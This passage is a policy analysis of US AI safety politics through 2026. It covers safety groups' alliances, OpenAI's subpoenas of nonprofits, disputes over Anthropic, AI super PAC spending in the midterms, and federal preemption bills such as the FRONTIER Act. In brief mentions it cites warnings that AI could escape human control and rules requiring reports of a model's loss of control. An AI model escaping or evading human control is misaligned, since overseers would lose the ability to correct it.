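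A comment Dean Ball made to Transformer in 2025, after he left the White House, shows why safety groups need such allies. He doubted that companies' disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust them more. Most people worried about jobs and about chatbots harming teenagers, which SB 53 did not address.

According to the California State Assembly, the coalition for SB 53 included unions and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic fairness. The bill helped workers most directly by protecting whistleblowers. That protection was in the first version, so the unions may not have bargained for it, and Wiener removed contractors from it despite the unions' support for the bill.

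Opponents of data centres are newer potential allies, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* noted that most local campaigns concern noise, the environment and electricity bills. It argued that blocking data centres in some states would only move construction elsewhere, and that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on AI development itself. A safety group that joined these campaigns could win many supporters without getting closer to the laws it wants.

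### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin made them public in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, and accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill. Encode had three full-time employees at the time (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

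Recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas said the company demanded private communications about the legislation and information about their contacts and funders, especially Elon Musk, according to The Decoder. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, was fighting the company in court. OpenAI said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for that case, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, played them down as routine.

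OpenAI's explanation covers some of the requests. Encode had criticised the company's plan to restructure, which Musk also opposed, so OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask whether he was paying for the criticism. But a lawsuit about Musk and OpenAI's structure doesn't obviously require a nonprofit's messages about a California safety bill. After seeing the scope of the material OpenAI wanted, the court said it was reconsidering its decision to allow the wider inquiry, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

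OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, but he said that when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He said the subpoena had made the group "uninsurable", which he considered another way of limiting speech.

Other groups became more cautious. Many nonprofit leaders asked to speak anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. That article also covered David Sacks's attacks on safety groups, so their fear can't be blamed on OpenAI alone. Encode, however, was lobbying in three more states within months, and Calvin continued to criticise OpenAI by name.

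### Should safety groups work with Anthropic?

Anthropic's support for state bills helps Encode and the Secure AI Project because it splits the industry and lets legislators answer the claim that no developer could comply.

Encode still criticises Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Calvin listed nine complaints. They included Anthropic's heavy spending on computing, its use of AI to speed up its own research, and its decision to drop a promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

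Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer raises standards for everyone and has far more influence at the frontier. He cited Anthropic's part in SB 53 as a sacrifice the company made when regulation was unpopular. He added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Outsiders can't easily check that claim because the legislature has refused to release companies' correspondence about SB 53.

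Preemption has done more damage to the alliance. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among a few congressional offices leaked in October. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it overrode more state law than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bipartisan proposal, and had weaker enforcement. He suspected that Anthropic wanted it passed in the last weeks of a Republican Congress. Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, called the bill fairly reasonable and pointed out that weaker emergency powers would be harder for a president to abuse, but he thought new bills should go further than FRONTIER.

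Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that preemption should be narrow and that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes him promising changes to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdowns. But Cimino also favoured common federal rules on incident reporting and the disclosure of tests. Those are the core of SB 53, so Anthropic was prepared to accept federal rules in place of part of a law it had helped its allies pass.

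The Center for AI Safety went much further than Calvin. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) reported that Hendrycks argued a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments.

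The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The allegation has some basis for SB 1047, which Anthropic backed only after Wiener softened it. It fits SB 53 less well, since Anthropic endorsed that bill while other large developers opposed it or stayed silent.

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Their aims differed. One signer, Guillaume Verdon, is a leading advocate of faster AI development, and others had founded competing companies. The signatures therefore show wide distrust of Anthropic but much less agreement on how to regulate it.

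Some conservatives have the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic and the safety groups are too close. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argued that Anthropic's investors fund the movement that demands regulation, and that the resulting rules will burden the company's competitors. Two early Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, are among the movement's largest donors. (Townhall says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large investment round, but Tallinn did.) Their money evidently doesn't guarantee loyalty to Anthropic, though. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and the Center still attacked Anthropic just before its stock-market listing.

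Other groups accept the company's help reluctantly. Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that he would prefer no AI money in politics but, while it remained legal, wanted some of it to support regulation.

Safety groups disagree about working with Anthropic partly because they disagree about what would make AI safe. Anthropic is worth helping if a responsible leader can get the rest of the industry to follow. But if the race to build AI is itself the danger, an ally that competes in it makes things worse, even if it supports good state bills. A group can support those bills without settling this question, as Encode does, but it needs to be able to oppose Anthropic when preemption comes up.

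### The case for Congress

In 2024 the argument for working in the states was that Congress was unlikely to act on AI safety, even though OpenAI and the trade associations said it was a federal matter. Republicans had promised to block serious federal legislation and to reverse President Biden's executive order on AI (The Nation, 2024).

Former staff of the Center for AI Policy argued for concentrating on Congress because, in their view, no other institution can both overrule companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars and make lasting rules. They also warned that congressional aides have very little time for AI, so a group that waits for a bill before contacting them will find that none of them know it. Lobbying in the states can't easily make up for years without contact in Congress.

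Wisor's argument about leverage partly answers this, and some evidence supports it. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and make them easier to enforce, in exchange for overriding many other state laws. Without the state laws, Congress would have had no such model to copy and less to offer the industry in return.

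But leverage is useful only to groups that can negotiate. Leicht complains that safety advocacy in Washington consists of a handful of organisations that use similar tactics and have strong incentives to protect their positions. He wants new donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that can reach candidates across the political spectrum.

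## Election spending by the industry and by supporters of regulation

In August 2025, AI investors began trying to influence elections as well as lobbying legislators, and supporters of regulation later did the same. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to data from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that money went to one Manhattan primary, where the industry's main group tried to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

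### From lobbying to elections

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and one month after the US Senate dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea of such a ban, according to Fortune (2025). In their launch statement, the group's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, promised to oppose a "vast force" that they said wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation. State legislation was therefore one of the group's stated reasons for forming, which is better evidence of a link than the timing alone.

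Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation and might not have existed without it. Kovacevich knows the industry well, but his association had opposed several of these bills, and opponents benefit from presenting state laws as one competitor's project. The failure of the ban is at least as good an explanation. Investors who wanted a single national rule had failed to get it from Congress, so they had a reason to try to change its membership.

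Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's election strategy, and its strategist Vlasto had advised that industry's main super PAC, Fairshake. The cryptocurrency super PACs spent over $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. They also supported two new senators who later voted for a major cryptocurrency law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. Such a fund can also affect politicians it never attacks, because they may fear being next.

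Kovacevich told News Times (2026) that technology companies' old lobbying strategy was "leave us alone", and that the crypto industry had realised nothing could replace political power. But the crypto industry's approach was harder to apply to AI. Few voters probably cared much about cryptocurrency rules, so legislators could please that industry with little risk of losing votes. Bores told Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that AI is a "broad issue" that affects nearly everyone. Brown's win in Ohio's Senate race in November 2026 supports Bores's view, because Brown had campaigned on voters' unease about data centres, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

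Supporters of regulation entered elections mainly because the industry had. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart announced Public First in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that a "Death Star" would destroy them for taking up AI policy. If that fear was realistic, supporters of state bills needed money for elections as well as for lobbying.

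### The groups and their donors

The table draws mainly on *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Meta's list of its committees, and Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics.

| Group | Main donors | Election committees | Nonprofit arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Think Big for Democrats; American Mission for Republicans; the closely linked Building the Future | Build American AI |
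| Public First | Donors to its nonprofit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Jobs and Democracy for Democrats; Defending Our Values for Republicans; Public First | Public First Action |
| Meta's state committees | Meta | American Technology Excellence Project; Forge the Future Project; Making Our Tomorrow; one for California | – |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees; teachers' and professors' unions | Guardrails Alliance | – |

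Leading the Future and Public First have almost the same structure, with separate committees for each party so that each network can support Democrats and Republicans at once. Leading the Future's leaders also come from both parties. Vlasto once advised the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Leading the Future's nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between October 2025 and the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

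The network announced $140 million in commitments, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried, but Citation Needed found that its three main super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million by July 2026. The nonprofit may have received some of the rest. Commitments can also fall through, and Greg Brockman later cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million. The announced figure may still matter as much as the amount raised, because the group hopes to deter legislators.

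Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In the first announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it hoped the money would promote, including transparency rules for frontier developers and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic did not mention any limit on election work. In the second announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were only for public education and policy, and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government.

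Because of this limit, it is imprecise to call Public First's super PACs Anthropic's. The gifts could still have affected elections, because Public First Action can pay for its policy work with Anthropic's money and use other donations, which might otherwise have paid for that work, to support candidates. Outsiders can't check whether this happens, because the nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money in May, which the company's limit doesn't cover.

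Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June. Most of it came from donors other than Anthropic, because Anthropic had made only its first gift by then. According to Axios, $20 million of the total had arrived in the previous ten days, around the time of Bores's primary.

Meta spent its money on elections in the states, where legislatures were writing AI laws. Its committees were ready to spend $65 million on state candidates, Jenkins reports, citing the New York Times. Meta and Google also created a $10 million super PAC, California Leads, to support candidates for the California legislature. By August the Tech Oversight Project had counted just over $20 million of AI money in state races, most of it from these two companies, so Meta was still well short of $65 million. Most of the ads the project collected for federal and state candidates didn't discuss AI. Their sponsors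 apparently wanted friendly legislators and saw little point in arguing about AI with voters.

Leading the Future was active in state races on a smaller scale. It endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and spent $800,000 on a candidate for governor of Kansas.

Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026, has the narrower purpose of opposing candidates who accept the AI industry's support. It aims to make that support lose candidates more votes than it wins them. Its donors include people from the two firms most closely associated with Leading the Future: current and former OpenAI employees, and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

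### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan when Leading the Future made him its first target. Newsday (2026) attributed the group's campaign against him to anger over his AI legislation. He had also promised to write stricter federal rules if he won, so the group also had reason to fear his future legislation. Still, no other election spending follows so directly from a frontier AI safety bill.

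Other legislators who wrote state AI laws did not face similar spending. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's broader AI law, also ran for Congress in 2026. By July, Leading the Future's super PACs had reported spending $8 million against Democrats, according to Citation Needed. That is roughly what they spent against Bores alone, so almost none of it went toward opposing anyone else. Writing an AI law evidently wasn't enough to make a candidate a target. The group may have wanted to make an example of only one candidate, or the reaction to its campaign against Bores may have discouraged it from attacking another.

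Bores's supporters in the AI world spent far more than his opponents. Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan and Bloomberg, against $8.1 million from Leading the Future. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for the two networks would put Public First's spending at about $13 million. Two other super PACs also supported Bores, one funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and the other by staff at AI companies and a trading firm. Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* calls the contest the second most expensive House primary on record.

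On 23 June, Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg came a distant third.

This result doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending caused Bores's defeat. AI groups on his side outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Lasher was already the favourite, and Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, supported him. A super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. But the race would have been tied if two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, and an $8 million campaign could have changed that many votes.

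The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Calvin supports regulation and has an interest in portraying the attacks as a failure. The attacks also brought in the money that supported Bores, so their effects are hard to separate. The networks' own polls don't settle the question. During the campaign, each network gave Transformer a poll suggesting that its side was making a difference, and the two polls contradicted each other (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*).

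The industry gained little in policy terms. The result kept a former engineer who had made AI regulation his speciality out of Congress, but the seat still went to a supporter of regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Public First also fell short of its goal, which according to Kovacevich was to show that it could elect a vocal champion of AI regulation.

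Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. Brockman cancelled his second $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees strongly objected. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again.

### What happened in November

Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, according to the Bloomberg report, which was published before two races had been called.

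Federal records show much smaller sums than the networks' own totals. Gage, using a tracker of reported election spending, found $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies and $44.4 million from all the groups on the other side. The networks' totals may also include state races, running costs and advertising by their nonprofits.

Wiener and Rutinel, who have both negotiated AI laws through a state legislature, won seats in the House. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, though it is unclear how much the group contributed to either victory.

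Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a candidate's party predicted the result better than either network's support did. The Democrats Public First supported won, while most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future supported Republicans in the first districts of Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. Its largest general-election spending was on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. Two committees spent $4.8 million to support her. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

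All five candidates Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a Democratic year. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing can't explain his defeat, though a single race isn't much evidence.

### Why win rates say little about influence

A network can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. In March or April, for example, Leading the Future announced support for three more Republicans after a string of primary victories. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* called all three districts reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed two of the candidates. By the summer the group had won 25 of its 28 primaries, with two still to come, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu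 reposted. Public First had won every primary it had entered except Bores's. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

So Leading the Future's 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, doesn't mean that it was better at winning elections. To measure the effect of the spending, a researcher would need to compare each result with what forecasters expected before the spending began. A group that raised a candidate's chances from 20% to 45% would have achieved more than one that helped a senator win by 25 points instead of 22, even if the first candidate lost.

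Winning candidates also don't always do what their supporters hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who won in Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the group spent nearly $600,000 supporting, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to its position, though he may have held that view already.

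A low win rate can also understate a group's influence. The Bloomberg report pointed out that stopping or diluting a federal law is much easier than passing one, so access to a few legislators can be enough. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesperson, similarly noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Friendly relations with a dozen senators in safe seats could therefore be worth more to the industry than winning a close House race.

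### Why both networks pulled back

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's late campaign for Graham increased that share, but Miller and colleagues also concluded that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections.

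Leading the Future preferred primaries because, according to UA.News, it thought its spending did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. That reasoning makes sense in the many districts where one party always wins, and it would have applied whatever the public thought of AI. Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. The group had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its two party committees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It finished the election with just over $20 million.

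Public hostility probably mattered too. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A candidate in a close race might reasonably have asked an AI super PAC to stay out of it.

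But the 56% may overstate how much AI affected votes, since the question combined AI with data centres and voters could name more than one factor. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

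Hostility to AI is a weaker explanation for Public First's retreat, because most voters agreed with its aims. Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but the group ended up supporting only 17 congressional candidates. The Bores campaign had used up much of Public First's money. The group also needs Republican allies, and joining the fight for control of Congress would have risked making enemies in one party or the other. Neither explanation is certain, but both fit a group that hopes to pass bipartisan legislation.

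### Did the threat change what legislators did?

If the networks' spending frightened legislators, the main effect would be bills that nobody introduced, which are hard to count. Bores warned during his campaign that the spending would deter other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that Leading the Future was trying to "intimidate" legislators out of working on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Kovacevich said that both networks were signaling to other politicians that the industry would attack those who pushed regulation without consulting it, and that Public First would protect them.

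These statements describe what the networks intended or what their opponents feared, and none identifies a legislator who dropped a bill. The closest example is a guess by one of Lapowsky's sources that fear of the super PAC influenced Hochul when she cut back the RAISE Act.

State votes in 2026 don't suggest widespread fear of the industry's election spending among legislators. Illinois passed its audit law at the height of the campaign against Bores, but legislators could vote for it without angering either OpenAI or Anthropic. Massachusetts is a better test, because only a month after Bores lost, its Senate passed rules that OpenAI opposed. But those rules were part of an economic bill that senators had many other reasons to support.

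In Utah, Doug Fiefia, whose bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate after attacking AI super PACs and technology billionaires and promising to keep working on AI. His victory shows that a Republican could defy the industry and still win, though he didn't face an $8 million campaign.

The clearest change was that politicians began to treat the industry's support as a liability. In April 2026, advocacy groups wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to reject help from Leading the Future, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By November, Democrats were running against AI companies in several of the most competitive races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, argued that members of Congress would now fear voters much more than pro-AI spending. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics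 clearly wasn't working.

Hashim predicts that members of the next Congress will fear the industry less after its losses, which would make a strong federal law easier to pass. But those losses came in a year when almost any Republican in a competitive seat was in danger, and a Democrat who fears a primary may give more weight to Bores's race than to Graham's. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028, and it still has more than twice as much money as it spent against Bores.

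## The campaign to override state AI laws from Washington

Leading the Future's donors turned to elections partly because Congress refused in July 2025 to block state AI laws. Supporters of a single national rule also kept seeking federal preemption of those laws through a defence bill, an executive order, a White House plan and two bipartisan House proposals. None of these has yet overridden a state frontier AI safety law. But each failure changed what supporters asked for next, and the House bill closest to their goal may now let stricter state laws stand.

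### From the moratorium to the executive order

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed the ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. It would have taken federal money from states that enforced AI regulations (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). OpenAI and Google supported it, while Anthropic, parents' groups, unions and safety groups opposed it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead".

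His allies next tried to block state AI rules through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 18 November, President Trump called on Republicans to do this in that bill or a separate one, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen instead called for national protections that would act as a "regulatory floor" under state law. That demand had little chance in a Republican Congress, but a year later the main House bill included it.

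Republican opposition did much to weaken the plan to put preemption in the defence bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed it in the House as federal overreach. Blackburn and Josh Hawley opposed it in the Senate, where a separate preemption bill would have needed 60 votes. By early December, Scalise said the defence bill wasn't the best place for preemption, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025).

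Trump then acted without Congress. The White House had held back a leaked draft order in November after Republicans objected, but on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which used the same main methods as the draft. The order required the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws became ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. This funding condition revived an element of Cruz's moratorium that the Senate had just rejected.

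An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the administration's efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

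The agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list was still stalled that spring, long after its deadline, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

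Colorado offers the best evidence that the administration's legal threats mattered. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state may have had other reasons for the rewrite. The 2024 act also wasn't a frontier AI safety law, and California, New York and Illinois didn't retreat in the same way. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

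### A White House letter to Utah

Federal officials also lobbied a state legislature directly. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

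HB 286 resembled California's SB 53 in most respects, including its thresholds. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. If they ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that children were likely to access, they would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued companies that retaliated against them.

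The White House letter called the bill "unfixable," which left its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, nothing to negotiate over. Most corporate lobbying on these bills had been different, with companies in California and New York asking for changes and usually getting some of them. White House officials don't file lobbying disclosures, so this pressure wouldn't appear in those records.

The bill cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate after the letter. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that leaders won't bring to a vote. The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, given that it came from a president and went to a Senate leader of the same party.

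Despite the pressure, Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. In June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

### Offering federal rules in exchange

The moratorium would have suspended state rules without putting federal ones in their place. The White House tried to fix this weakness in its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, which combined preemption with protections for children, for consumers facing scams and higher energy costs, and for people whose voice or likeness others copy. It asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" but to leave states their general consumer laws, child protection, zoning and rules for their own use of AI. It also opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

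Blackburn, who had led the Senate's removal of the moratorium, now proposed her own bill, which combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservative speech. Her change of position suggests that some Republicans had objected less to preemption itself than to getting nothing in return. But the framework offered little on catastrophic risk. EPIC called it "light on protection", while Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, welcomed its urgency and warned that an overly restrictive law might be challenged in court.

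Companies had a reason to seek preemption quickly. At a Washington event in May, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said preemption would get harder the longer Congress waited, because states were adopting different laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that analysts at the event also said major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for preemption.

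Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered much stricter federal rules. Their 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released as a discussion draft on 4 June, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay licensed outside auditors to examine them twice a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them.

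Accounts of the draft disagree about what would have happened to the existing frontier safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. Critics saw little difference between federalising a law and eliminating it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Developers would have had much the same duties under the national version, but state legislatures could no longer have added to them.

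Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the union federation AFL-CIO criticised its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

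On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, Fiefia among them, also opposed the freeze in a joint letter. They predicted that the industry would use the clause in court to get state laws struck down. Their concern was plausible, because "development" and "use" overlap. For example, a state rule against chatbots encouraging self-harm regulates use, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply.

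### The FRONTIER Act and Section 9(b)

Obernolte and Trahan responded by dividing their draft into separate bills by subject, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They put the rules on catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. They also narrowed the preemption clause to match those rules but dropped the clause's three-year limit.

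Under Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state or local government could "adopt or enforce" a rule that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what they disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- audits, evaluations or certification of that work by outsiders;
- reports to governments about safety incidents.

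States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

The bill doesn't define "new". It could mean obligations that states adopt after the federal law, which would spare all three existing frontier laws, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the sponsors clearly meant to reach existing laws. A court might still decide that the text doesn't cover them.

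Another drafting problem is that the FRONTIER Act protects more companies from state rules than it regulates. Its federal duties apply only to companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. If a company built a smaller model that was unusually good at designing viruses, the Act would put no duties on it, and a state couldn't make it disclose how it managed that risk. This gap would matter more as developers learned to get dangerous abilities from less computing.

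The clause also leaves some state powers alone. It doesn't mention whistleblower protection, so that part of SB 53 would probably survive. It also doesn't mention orders to stop a dangerous model, which California officials proposed in November, but a developer could argue that such orders conflict with the bill's own emergency powers. Those powers would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding.

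In exchange, the bill would go further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener's amendments to SB 53 removed that requirement in most cases. The largest developers would also need licensed outside organisations to assess, on a continuing basis, whether their safeguards were adequate, which goes beyond Illinois's compliance audits.

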